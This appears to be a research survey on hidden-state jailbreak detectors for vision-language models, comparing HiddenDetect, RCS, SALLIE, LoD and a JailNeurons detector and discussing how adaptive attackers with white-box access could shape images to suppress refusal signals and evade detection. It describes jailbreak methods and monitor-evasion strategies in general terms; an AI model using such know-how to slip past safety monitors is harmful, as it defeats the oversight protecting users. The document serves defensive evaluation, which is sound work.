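# Robustness of Hidden-State Jailbreak Detectors for Vision-Language Models Against Adaptive Attacks

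## Vision-language models, jailbreak images and hidden-state detectors

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and responds in text. For example, a user can give it a photograph of a road junction and ask what color the traffic light is. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful material, such as help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce output it would normally refuse. With a VLM, some or all of the jailbreak can be in the image.

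One proposed defense uses the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers a VLM computes as it processes an input. Harmful requests tend to leave a different pattern in them from harmless ones. A hidden-state detector checks for that pattern, usually before the model has produced any output, and flags the input if it looks unsafe. How well this works against an attacker who knows about the detector is an open question. To succeed, the attacker's image must keep the model's internal safety signal low without garbling the request so much that the model no longer gives a harmful answer.

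### From picture to first word

Most current VLMs use a small connector to join an image encoder to a language model. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe how LLaVA 1.5, a popular open model, processes an image. Given the photograph of the junction, LLaVA crops it to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches. The encoder, CLIP, is a network trained to match pictures with their captions. It turns each patch into a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The connector then converts each vector into a visual token, which is in the format the language model accepts.

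The model splits the question about the traffic light into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each one. It puts the 576 visual tokens and the text vectors in a single sequence, and the language model then processes image patches much as it processes words.

A word's vector comes from a fixed table, so a person typing can only choose among the table's entries. A patch's vector is computed from pixel values, and slightly changing the pixels can move the vector slightly, to values that match no word. Neo and colleagues note that the connector's outputs have no meaning when decoded as words. Someone who controls the image therefore has finer control over the model's input than someone who can only type.

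The language model itself is a stack of layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position in the row. The vector that position $i$ holds after layer $l$ is its hidden state, $h_i^l$. The update is a sum:

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $a_i^l$ is the contribution of the layer's attention step, which draws information from other positions, and $f_i^l$ is the contribution of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Since each layer adds to the previous state instead of replacing it, a hidden state halfway through the layers is something like a draft of the final one.

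Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In most current VLMs the image comes first, so the question's tokens can draw on the image, but the visual tokens carry nothing from the question, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*. When the image follows the request instead, the hidden states at the request's tokens are the same as they would be without an image, so the image can affect only the positions from the image onward. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* to work out where an image can have an effect.

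In either order, the final position can draw on the whole input. It usually holds a formatting token that the chat software adds after the user's message. The model multiplies the last layer's state at this position by a matrix $W_U$, called the unembedding matrix, to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities and takes the first output word from them. That word might be "Red" for the junction, or "Sorry" for a request the model declines. The model then appends the word to the input and runs again to get the next word. Because a decision to refuse often shows in the first word, the final position is a natural place to look for it. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) takes its readings there.

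In Qwen3-VL, a newer model, the connector merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into a single visual token, and the model also feeds features from several depths of the encoder into corresponding layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Because image information enters at more than one layer, a middle layer in such a model may not play quite the same role as in LLaVA.

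### Reading a middle layer

A hidden state is unreadable as it stands. The usual way to make sense of one is the logit lens, which takes the step that normally comes after the last layer and applies it early. For any layer $l$ below the top,

$$p_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}(h_i^l W_U)$$

where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, as if the model had to choose a word at that layer. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a browser tool for exploring language models, show an example with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the state at the token "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Neo and colleagues applied the lens to visual tokens and found that they, too, drift toward readable words for what the picture contains as they pass up through the layers, although nobody had trained the model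 to do this.

The words relevant to safety are those typical of refusals, such as "sorry" or "cannot". If a middle layer's state at the final position ranks such words highly, that is a refusal signal, regardless of what the model then writes.

The lens applies a matrix trained for the last layer to earlier layers, so it assumes that those layers represent things in the same way. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) lists this assumption as the method's main limitation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to give plausible readings on some language models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. Even a clear reading shows only what information is present. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked word, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word. The second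 problem is more worrying for a detector because, at least in principle, an input could remove the refusal words from the reading while the model still interprets the request correctly.

### Three kinds of jailbreak image

Attackers have used images against VLMs in three main ways. The simplest is the typographic attack, which presents harmful text as an image. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defending against such images, explains that VLMs read lettering in images and tend to treat it as meaningful content. Safety training done mainly on typed text may not carry over to the same words in an image.

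Other attacks illustrate the request with a generated picture, usually from a text-to-image model. The typed text may still be openly harmful, or it may be vague, so that the meaning comes from the picture. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) call the first case explicitly harmful and the second implicitly harmful. The distinction affects what researchers can conclude about the model's inner workings. Some test sets combine illustration and lettering in one image.

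An optimized image looks ordinary to a person. The attacker starts from a harmless picture and makes small changes to its pixels, guided by gradients, which measure how the model's output would change with each pixel. Computing gradients directly requires the model's weights. Optimized images are the most relevant type for studying informed attackers, because an attacker who can adjust pixels according to the model's response can in principle also adjust them according to a detector's. An attacker who uses lettering or an illustration mostly chooses content and layout, and can make far fewer fine adjustments.

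### Recognition without refusal

A model might answer a harmful request because its hidden states for the input don't encode the harm, or it might answer even though they do. A detector that reads these states depends on the second case being common, and the best evidence that it happens comes from text models.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden states at two positions near the end of the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, and harmful instructions that the model accepted still tended to sit with the harmful group. At the last token of the full input, including the formatting tokens, the states grouped by whether the model accepted the instruction, regardless of whether it was harmful.

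The grouping alone might be a coincidence of geometry, so the researchers also shifted the hidden states of harmless instructions along one direction or the other and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Shifting along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, but shifting along the refusal direction generally left it at no, even though that kind of shift makes the model refuse. These models therefore represent harmfulness and refusal separately to some degree, and a jailbreak can weaken the refusal representation without much changing the harmfulness one.

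Wei and colleagues argue that VLMs behave similarly, which they call "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse". In three open VLMs, they found that the final-token states of harmless requests, refused harmful requests and answered harmful requests formed three distinguishable groups. They also found that harmful answers often contained safety warnings, which is hard to explain if the model had missed the harm. Supporters of the rival account, "safety perception failure", argue that adding an image damages the recognition itself. Wei and colleagues object that this account was based on implicitly harmful inputs, where rewording the text might have caused the jailbreak and a picture may be a poor way to convey something like fraud. The objection is fair, but Wei and colleagues separated the three groups using requests whose text was openly harmful, so the models could have recognized the harm from the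 text alone. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about inputs in which the picture carries all the harm.

Not every jailbreak leaves the model's recognition of harm intact. In *HARC*, a defense paper on text models, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that some successful attacks also suppress the harm signal across the prompt, and that the signal returns only when the model is writing the harmful answer. A detector that stops reading before the first output word would miss it.

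It therefore matters whether a detector tracks refusal or harm recognition. A detector of refusal words relies on those words remaining detectable in the middle layers even when the final layer favors an answer. Jailbreaks already weaken refusal, so the changes that get an attacker an answer may also help evade this detector. Harm recognition seems harder to remove, because a model presumably has to represent what a request is about in order to fulfil it. This argument is plausible but unproven, since a model might represent a request's content without representing it as harmful.

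These detectors still have practical advantages. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation, and a detector can do so before the model generates any harmful text. The hidden states also reflect how that particular model has combined the image and the text. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such internal signals may retain evidence of malicious intent even after an attacker has reworded a prompt so that surface filters miss it.

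An external guard classifier does a similar job, but it is a separate model that classifies the input or output without access to the protected model's hidden states. An operator can use one with a model whose weights are secret, replace it without changing that model, and have it check the finished answer. However, a guard requires an extra model run, and it processes the image separately from the VLM. If it fails to recognize text in an image, it will pass a request that the VLM can read. A hidden-state detector avoids this mismatch because it uses the same computation that produces the answer. But this also means that a single perturbation to the image can affect both the detector's evidence and the model's answer through the same encoder and layers, whereas an attacker facing a guard has to get past two models with different weights.

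### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test runs a detector on attacks designed without regard to that detector. For example, Tehabsim and colleagues compared four detectors on text models using twelve families of jailbreak prompts from an earlier release. When they built new prompts from that release, they reused its optimized text strings without optimizing them again. Tests like this are a reasonable guide to how a detector handles jailbreaks already in circulation.

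An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the specific defense it targets. In the hardest case for the defense, the attacker has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model and the detector, including their weights, gradients and thresholds. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call a defense's success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". A detector that misses old jailbreaks will also fail against an informed attacker, who can reuse them, but a detector that catches them may still miss an attack designed to evade it.

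The old attacks were designed to produce harmful answers, without regard to which words a middle layer ranked highly. Even if they leave a strong trace, that does not establish that every successful attack must leave one. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference between random testing and deliberate attack with a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defenses for language models, treats the failure of apparently robust defenses under adaptive attack as a recurring pattern.

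Jiang and colleagues write that their method assumes unsafe prompts consistently produce distinct activation patterns, and they acknowledge that some adversarial inputs may still evade it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker searches for an unsafe prompt that breaks this assumption.

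## How the detectors turn hidden states into a score

A hidden-state detector reduces thousands of numbers to a single score, which the operator compares with a threshold. HiddenDetect does this with a short list of words. Other detectors measure distances to stored examples or use small classifiers trained on safe and unsafe inputs. Each method discards most of the information in the hidden states, and an attacker who knows the method would need an image that changes the information it keeps.

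### A list of twenty words

Jiang and colleagues started HiddenDetect's word list with the most frequent refusal words in a model's responses to harmful prompts with images. They then applied the logit lens to the final position at every layer and added any missing refusal-related tokens from each layer's five highest-scoring tokens. They repeated this process until they found almost no new ones.

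Some of the twenty tokens on the published list belong to apologies and refusals, such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "shouldn". Others, such as "illegal", "dangerous", "criminal" and "deadly", describe the request. The list therefore mixes two signals that Zhao and colleagues separated in text models, refusal and the recognition of harm. This could help the detector, since a jailbreak that weakens the refusal signal may leave the harm signal in place. But Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much each group of words contributes to the score.

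The refusal vector $r$ has one entry for every token in the model's vocabulary: 1 for the twenty tokens on the list and 0 for all the others. For each layer $l$, HiddenDetect computes

$$F_l = \cos(h_l, r) = \frac{h_l \cdot r}{\|h_l\|\,\|r\|}$$

Here $h_l$ is the list of vocabulary scores obtained by multiplying the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding matrix. HiddenDetect uses these scores without converting them to probabilities.

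Because $r$ contains only zeros and ones, the numerator is the sum of the twenty tokens' scores. The length of $r$ is $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.47. $F_l$ therefore measures how large the twenty tokens' scores are compared with the scores of the whole vocabulary. If all the tokens in a 32,000-token vocabulary had the same positive score, $F_l$ would be $\sqrt{20/32{,}000}$, or 0.025. Doubling every score would leave $F_l$ unchanged. A layer can rank "sorry" first and still have a low $F_l$ if the other nineteen tokens score poorly.

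### Choosing the layers and adding them up

Not every layer is informative, so Jiang and colleagues used twelve example prompts to find the useful ones. Six were unsafe and six were safe, and in each group four came with an image. They averaged $F_l$ over each group and took the difference:

$$F'_l = F_l^{\text{unsafe}} - F_l^{\text{safe}}$$

The difference tended to rise in the middle layers and shrink toward the end. Jiang and colleagues call a layer safety-aware if its difference is positive, but the detector uses a stricter rule. It sets the final layer's difference as a threshold and keeps all layers from the first that exceeds it through the last that does. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has 32 layers, this gives layers 16 to 29, counting from zero.

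Twelve prompts are a small sample for choosing layers. The unsafe examples include images with lettering, as do the attacks in the later tests, so the choice of layers is not fully independent of those attacks.

HiddenDetect combines the chosen layers with the trapezoid rule, which averages each pair of neighboring scores and adds up the averages. If the range runs from layer $a$ to layer $b$,

$$s(F) = \sum_{l=a}^{b-1} \frac{F_l + F_{l+1}}{2}$$

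Suppose the range has only three layers and an input scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two scores average 0.2 and the last two average 0.25, for a total of 0.45. Another input scores 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, which gives 0.075 plus 0.10, or 0.175. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector flags the first input and passes the second.

An input with scores of 0, 0.45 and 0 would also total 0.45. The sum measures how much refusal signal the range contains but not where it occurs. Jiang and colleagues found that the signal tends to peak later when a jailbreak uses an image, but this shift does not affect the score unless it moves the signal toward or past the edge of the range.

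### HiddenDetect on existing attacks

Jiang and colleagues tested the detector on three VLMs with two sets of text prompts and two sets made up mainly of images. XSTest contains 200 unsafe text prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which only sound dangerous. FigTxt and FigImg contain the requests from FigStep, a collection of typographic jailbreaks, as text and as images respectively. MM-SafetyBench contains lettering, generated illustrations and mixtures of the two.

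The reported metric, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every attack scores above every harmless input.

| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 |
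| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 |

The strongest competitor in the main comparison was GradSafe, a detector that examines the model's gradients. It averaged 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721 on the same three models.

The choice of layers accounts for much of HiddenDetect's performance on typographic images. With the chosen layers, its AUROC on FigImg was 0.830. With all layers it fell to 0.640, and with only the layers outside the range it was 0.502, which is chance. The effect was smaller on MM-SafetyBench, where the three figures were 0.977, 0.960 and 0.750. (This experiment used a plain sum instead of the trapezoid rule, so its figures differ slightly from those in the table.)

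Another experiment suggests that these layers help produce refusals as well as reflect them. When Jiang and colleagues multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA by 1.1, the number of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model rejected rose from 33 to 47, and a factor of 1.2 raised it to 49. This is encouraging for a detector, because a signal with some role in the model's behavior is less likely to be an accident of the test data. An attacker may still be able to suppress the signal, since jailbreaks aim to suppress refusal.

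Later researchers got weaker results from the same detector. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on LLaVA, its AUROC was 0.577 on FigStep and 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench. The harmless inputs came from MM-Vet v2, the successor to the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues had used. On a broader mixture of text and images, the detector's AUROC was 0.901, but at the threshold used it flagged 79.9% of attacks and 16.8% of harmless inputs.

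### How much depends on the harmless images

All the harmless images in HiddenDetect's image tests come from MM-Vet, which tests whether a VLM can recognize objects, read text and describe scenes. The FigImg attacks are images of lettering in a common style. A detector could therefore do well by responding to an image's format, even if it misses the harm. HiddenDetect has no trained weights, which limits how much it can learn about format, but the scores of words like "warning" or "Subject" might still differ between a page of text and a photograph for reasons unrelated to safety.

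In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran HiddenDetect on the same five attacks twice, changing only the harmless inputs from the SEED-Bench benchmark to MM-Vet v2. The detector's average AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.807 on LLaVA and from 0.941 to 0.820 on CogVLM, but rose from 0.676 to 0.816 on Qwen2.5-VL. These shifts of 6 to 14 points come entirely from the change in harmless inputs.

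This means that an AUROC measured against one benchmark is a poor guide to performance on another. It doesn't prove that HiddenDetect recognizes format, because harmless sets also differ in subject and difficulty. A better test would pair each jailbreak image with a harmless one in the same style, such as a numbered list of baking steps in the same font. XSTest does something similar for text, and HiddenDetect's AUROC on it is well below its AUROC on FigTxt for all three models.

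### Distances to known examples

Without using a word list, Hua and colleagues' method, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), measures whether an input's hidden state is closer to those of known harmless inputs or known malicious ones.

The detector first needs a layer where harmful and harmless prompts separate. To find one, Hua and colleagues used pairs of prompts with almost the same wording but different intent. In one pair, the first prompt is about how to snipe bargains on a shopping site and the second is about how to snipe a person there. The prompts in a pair hardly differ in topic or style, so a layer that separates the two groups is probably responding to their meaning. For each layer, they measured the gap between the groups, how tightly each group clusters, and how far apart the group centers are relative to the spread around them. The middle layers separated the groups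 best, specifically layers 14 to 16 in LLaVA and 20 to 22 in Qwen2.5-VL.

A hidden state in LLaVA has 4,096 numbers, and Hua and colleagues had only about 2,000 training examples. Distances are unreliable with so many dimensions and so little data. They therefore trained a small network to compress each state to 256 numbers. The training pulls inputs from the same dataset together and pushes different datasets apart. It also penalizes the network whenever the centers of the harmless and malicious groups are closer than a set margin:

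$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max(0,\; m_s - \|\mu_{\text{benign}} - \mu_{\text{malicious}}\|)$$

where $m_s$ is the margin and each $\mu$ is a group's center.

RCS comes in two versions, which use this compressed vector $z$ differently. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) treats each training dataset as a cloud of points with a center $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far the cloud spreads in each direction. The distance from $z$ to a cloud is

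$$D_M(z, \mu, \Sigma) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

and the score is the distance to the nearest harmless cloud minus the distance to the nearest malicious one:

$$s_{\text{MCD}} = \min_{d \in \text{benign}} D_M(z, \mu_d, \Sigma_d) - \min_{d \in \text{malicious}} D_M(z, \mu_d, \Sigma_d)$$

A high score means the input is closer to the malicious examples, as measured by $D_M$. In one dimension, $D_M$ is the number of standard deviations between a point and the center. For example, an input might lie 3 units from a harmless center with a standard deviation of 3, and 2 units from a malicious center with a standard deviation of 0.5. It is nearer to the malicious center in plain distance, but its $D_M$ is 1 for the harmless center and 4 for the malicious one. The score is 1 − 4 = −3, well on the harmless side, because the input falls within the typical spread of the harmless examples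 but far outside that of the malicious ones.

The other version, K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD), makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It scales every vector to length 1 and compares the distances to the $k$-th nearest example of each kind, with $k$ set to 50:

$$s_{\text{KCD}} = \|z - z^{\text{benign}}_{(k)}\| - \|z - z^{\text{malicious}}_{(k)}\|$$

If the 50th nearest harmless example is 0.9 away and the 50th nearest malicious one is 0.4 away, the score is the difference, 0.5. Using the 50th neighbor instead of the first keeps a few odd examples from deciding the outcome.

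For one of their attack collections, Hua and colleagues trained on two families of attacks and tested on a third. On LLaVA's layer 16, MCD had an average AUROC of 0.986 and KCD 0.977, compared with 0.901 for HiddenDetect on the same test. At the chosen thresholds, MCD caught 97.2% of attacks and flagged 15.2% of harmless inputs, while KCD caught 94.1% and flagged 10.1%. On Qwen2.5-VL, MCD flagged 24% or more of harmless inputs. Results also varied noticeably with the random starting point of the compression network, which Hua and colleagues attribute to the network's small training set.

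An RCS decision thus depends on where one layer's final hidden state falls among the training examples, and no particular word has to score highly. RCS is weak against attacks that resemble nothing in the malicious set. Hua and colleagues found this with multi-turn jailbreaks, where each message seems innocent but the conversation gradually becomes harmful. Both versions of RCS failed to detect these attacks until five to ten examples were added to the training data, after which detection improved sharply. Such quick adaptation helps against attacks that someone has already noticed, but an informed attacker would look for another kind of input that the examples don't cover.

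### Counting neighbors across layers

SALLIE, from Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, also relies on neighbors, but it counts them instead of measuring how far away they are. It has no trained compression step, although it can use a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to shorten the vectors. At each layer, the detector finds the $k$ stored examples whose hidden states point in the most similar direction to the input's. The layer's score is the share of them that are malicious, and the final score is the average over a range of layers $\mathcal{L}$:

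$$p^{(l)} = \frac{\text{malicious neighbors at layer } l}{k}, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} p^{(l)}$$

With five neighbors and two layers, an input with four malicious neighbors at one layer and three at the other gets layer scores of 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. The detector flags the input if the threshold is 0.7 or lower.

The stored set contains about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples of text and images. The malicious examples include both jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text or an image that tries to override the instructions an application has given its model.

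Azov and colleagues compared three levels of effort in setting up the detector for a new VLM. The shared regime uses the same number of neighbors, vector length, relative layer depth and threshold for every model. The threshold-only regime keeps the first three fixed and adjusts the threshold for each model. Full calibration selects all four settings separately for each model. In all three regimes, the stored examples have to come from the model being monitored, because hidden states from different models are not comparable.

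The table gives the F1 score for each regime. F1 combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and it reaches 1 only if both are 100%.

| Model | Input | Shared | Threshold-only | Full calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4 | Text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma-4 | Images | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |
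| Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.68 alone raised Phi-3.5's F1 on images from 0.50 to 0.99. Adjusting only the threshold also raised Gemma-4's F1 on images from 0.68 to 0.98, even though Azov and colleagues had not used that model in their search for shared settings. In both cases the hidden states already separated attacks from harmless images, but the threshold was in the wrong place. SmolVLM2 did poorly on images under every regime, so calibration alone can't explain its results. Azov and colleagues suggest that its safety training may matter, but the models also differ in size, design and training data.

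More calibration didn't always help. Azov and colleagues set each threshold to flag at most 0.1% of harmless inputs in a validation set. With full calibration, SALLIE on Phi-3.5 flagged 11% of the harmless images in the test set, about a hundred times the target. All 1,000 harmless validation images came from one dataset, while the test images came from others. The source of the harmless images also affected HiddenDetect's AUROC, and here it made the threshold unreliable.

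A detector with a good average result can also miss every attack of one kind. For one part of the test, Azov and colleagues rendered 140 prompt injections as images, in a layout absent from the stored examples. SALLIE caught all of them on Phi-3.5 and none on Gemma-3. When Azov and colleagues averaged Gemma-3's hidden states over all positions instead of using only the last one, the detector missed 24%. The hidden states evidently contained usable evidence about these images that the last-position version did not detect.

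### Learning what safe inputs look like

Unlike RCS and SALLIE, Learning to Detect (LoD) needs no examples of attacks. It is trained on safe inputs and on harmful requests that are not disguised as jailbreaks. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, a later version of their paper.

LoD has two stages. The first is a linear classifier for each layer, which takes the hidden state $e^l$ at the final position and estimates the probability that the input is unsafe:

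$$C_l(e^l) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^T e^l + b)$$

LoD trains the weights $w$ and $b$ on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs with matching generated images, and a sigmoid converts the classifier's output to a number between 0 and 1. LoD keeps only the layers where the classifier was at least 90% accurate on separate examples. The result for each input is a list $S$ of harm estimates, one per kept layer.

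The second stage is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Liang and colleagues trained it on the lists from 320 safe inputs only. It learns to rebuild the patterns typical of safe inputs and does badly on others, so the error in its reconstruction $\hat{S}$ can serve as the score:

$$\delta = \|\hat{S} - S\|^2$$

Suppose three layers give an input the estimates 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The squared errors are 0, 0.01 and 0.36, which add up to a score of 0.37. A safe input with estimates near 0.1 at all three layers would have a score close to zero.

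The second stage is necessary because jailbreaks partly succeed in lowering the harm estimates. On average, the estimates for attacked inputs lay between those for safe inputs and those for plain harmful requests. At a typical layer, the estimates for safe and attacked inputs overlapped over more than 40% of their range, so the second stage relies on the pattern across layers to detect an attack. When Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder HiddenDetect's layer scores instead of the classifiers' estimates, AUROC fell, in one case from 0.982 to 0.811. Scores based on the twenty words apparently leave out safety information that a trained classifier can find.

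The classifiers may be detecting differences in style and subject as well as safety, because the safe examples were questions about everyday scenes and the unsafe ones were requests for help with harmful acts. Their accuracy passed 90% by the fourth layer, which is early for a judgment about harm. Taking the harmful requests from a different source made little difference to the results. But Liang and colleagues did not test safe and unsafe prompts with matched wording, whereas Hua and colleagues did so when choosing their layers.

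LoD's average AUROC across six attacks, including optimized images, was 0.982 on LLaVA, 0.984 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 on CogVLM, with harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2. The earlier version of the paper reported 0.9999 on all three models with SEED-Bench as the harmless set, and between 0.968 and 0.982 with MM-Vet v2.

LoD catches far fewer attacks at a strict threshold than these figures suggest. When Liang and colleagues allowed only 1% false positives, it caught an average of 48.7% of attacks on LLaVA, 76.4% on Qwen2.5-VL and 71.7% on CogVLM. Its AUROC on LLaVA against attacks that used flowchart images was 0.990, but it caught only 47.7% of them at the 1% setting. At the same setting, on all three models, it caught none of the attacks from MML, a method that splits the harmful request between image and text. A few harmless inputs with very high scores barely change AUROC, which averages over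 all possible thresholds, but they determine where a 1% threshold must be set. In one case, a harmless request for code to reproduce a figure scored higher than an MML attack. With a looser threshold, meant to allow about 10% false positives, LoD's F1 score against MML on LLaVA was 0.955.

Hua and colleagues argue that because their detector's AUROC values are near 0.99, it would still catch most attacks at a false positive rate below 1%. They may be right, but LoD's results on flowcharts show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this.

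A detector trained only on safe inputs may also flag anything unfamiliar. Hua and colleagues showed this with JailDAM, which models only harmless inputs and uses CLIP's representations instead of the VLM's hidden states. When they added new kinds of harmless images, including medical ones, the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 95% to 57%. LoD seems less prone to this. On LLaVA, exam questions in art, computer science and mathematics had average scores between 0.03 and 0.11, compared with 0.10 for MM-Vet v2 and at least 0.48 for each set of attacks. However, these averages can hide the unusually high individual scores that cause false alarms.

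### Tests aimed at the detectors

None of the results so far involve an attacker trying to evade the detector being tested. Jiang and colleagues report no such test for HiddenDetect. In their main text, Hua and colleagues only note that attackers could study a published defense and design around it. The attacks in SALLIE's test set all come from existing benchmarks, although the layout of the 140 rendered prompts is new. Liang and colleagues write that their evaluation cannot fully anticipate attacks that manipulate internal representations.

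The exception is the detector in *From "Sure" to "Sorry"* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026). It uses what they call JailNeurons, individual entries in the hidden state that seem to help a jailbreak succeed. To find them, they searched successful jailbreaks for the smallest set of entries whose suppression would push the model from a harmful answer toward "Sorry". At their usual settings, fewer than 2% of entries qualified. Suppressing these entries in a single layer of LLaVA raised the probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to between 25% and 46%, while suppressing five times as many random entries had almost no effect. The detector is a linear classifier that uses the values of these entries at several layers.

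As with other detectors, the classifier's false-positive rate depends on the harmless data used to train it. When Gan and colleagues trained it on LLaVA with MM-Vet as the harmless set, it flagged at most 2.2% of the inputs in each of five harmless collections. When they used multiple-choice image questions instead, it flagged 34.6% of ordinary text prompts. They suggest that the classifier had learned superficial cues, such as whether the input contained an image.

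Gan and colleagues then tested the detector against an attacker who had full knowledge of it and who shaped images both to obtain a harmful answer and to avoid detection. The detector still caught 90.3% of these attacks. This is the most direct evidence among these papers that a hidden-state signal can remain useful against an informed attacker who controls the image. However, they don't report how many of the images obtained a harmful answer, so the share of attempts that both worked and escaped detection could be anywhere from zero to 9.7%. The result also covers only one attack, which the detector's designers devised, so a better attack might escape detection more often.

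## How robustness to an informed attacker is measured

Gan and colleagues' test did not report the most important figure, the share of attempts that both obtain a harmful answer and escape detection. A fair test has to report that share, along with what the attacker knew, the detector's threshold and how hard the attacker tried. Researchers developed most of the standards for such tests on image classifiers between 2017 and 2020, after many defenses that had looked strong turned out to be weak. Some of those standards are harder to apply to language models.

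### What the attacker knows

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Carlini and colleagues consider it part of the defense, because nobody can refute a claim of robustness that doesn't specify the attacker. For a hidden-state detector, the attacker's knowledge might be any of the following.

| The attacker knows | A deployment like this |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector | A chat service whose users paste in jailbreaks they found online |
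| The design, but not the trained parts | A company using a published method with its own private examples |
| The yes-or-no answers | A public interface that shows a standard message when it blocks a request |
| The scores | A moderation service that returns a confidence value with each decision |
| Everything | A company's service built on an open-weight VLM and a published detector |

In the last case, attackers can download the same model and detector, test images privately and send the service only those that work. (Someone who just wants harmful text from an open-weight model can run it without the detector, so no detector protects a downloaded copy.)

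Keeping a detector's trained parts private may protect it less than expected. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten detectors of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. One detector compared the classifier's last hidden layer with stored examples. On pictures of handwritten digits, attackers who had only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender also had, built their own version of the detector and evaded the real one as easily as if they had known its trained parts. RCS and SALLIE also rely on stored examples, but the result may not carry over to them because they use much larger models.

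If an operator keeps only the threshold secret, it is still safer to assume that the attacker knows it. Carlini and colleagues accept some secrets, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. A threshold meets neither condition well, because the operator can move it only within the range that keeps false alarms tolerable, and every yes-or-no answer reveals which side of it an input fell on. An attacker who can compute the scores on a local copy could also aim for a score well below any plausible threshold.

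A detector that withstands white-box attackers should also withstand less informed ones, but the reverse doesn't follow. A company that keeps its VLM's weights secret may reasonably test against less informed attackers, as long as it limits its claims to them. Even then, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends assuming that the attacker at least knows the architecture and training method and can query the model.

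### Harmful output without a flag

An attacker succeeds only if the same input produces harmful output and avoids a flag. Attack success rate (ASR) and the share of attacks that escape the detector can therefore each mislead when reported alone. ASR includes attacks that the detector would have stopped, and the escape rate includes images that garble the request so badly that the model gives no useful answer.

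*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) shows both problems in tests on a text model. When the attack was designed only to evade the detector, one version succeeded on all 100 prompts but never produced harmful output. When it was designed only to weaken refusal, 6 of 98 attack prompts both produced harmful output and evaded the detector.

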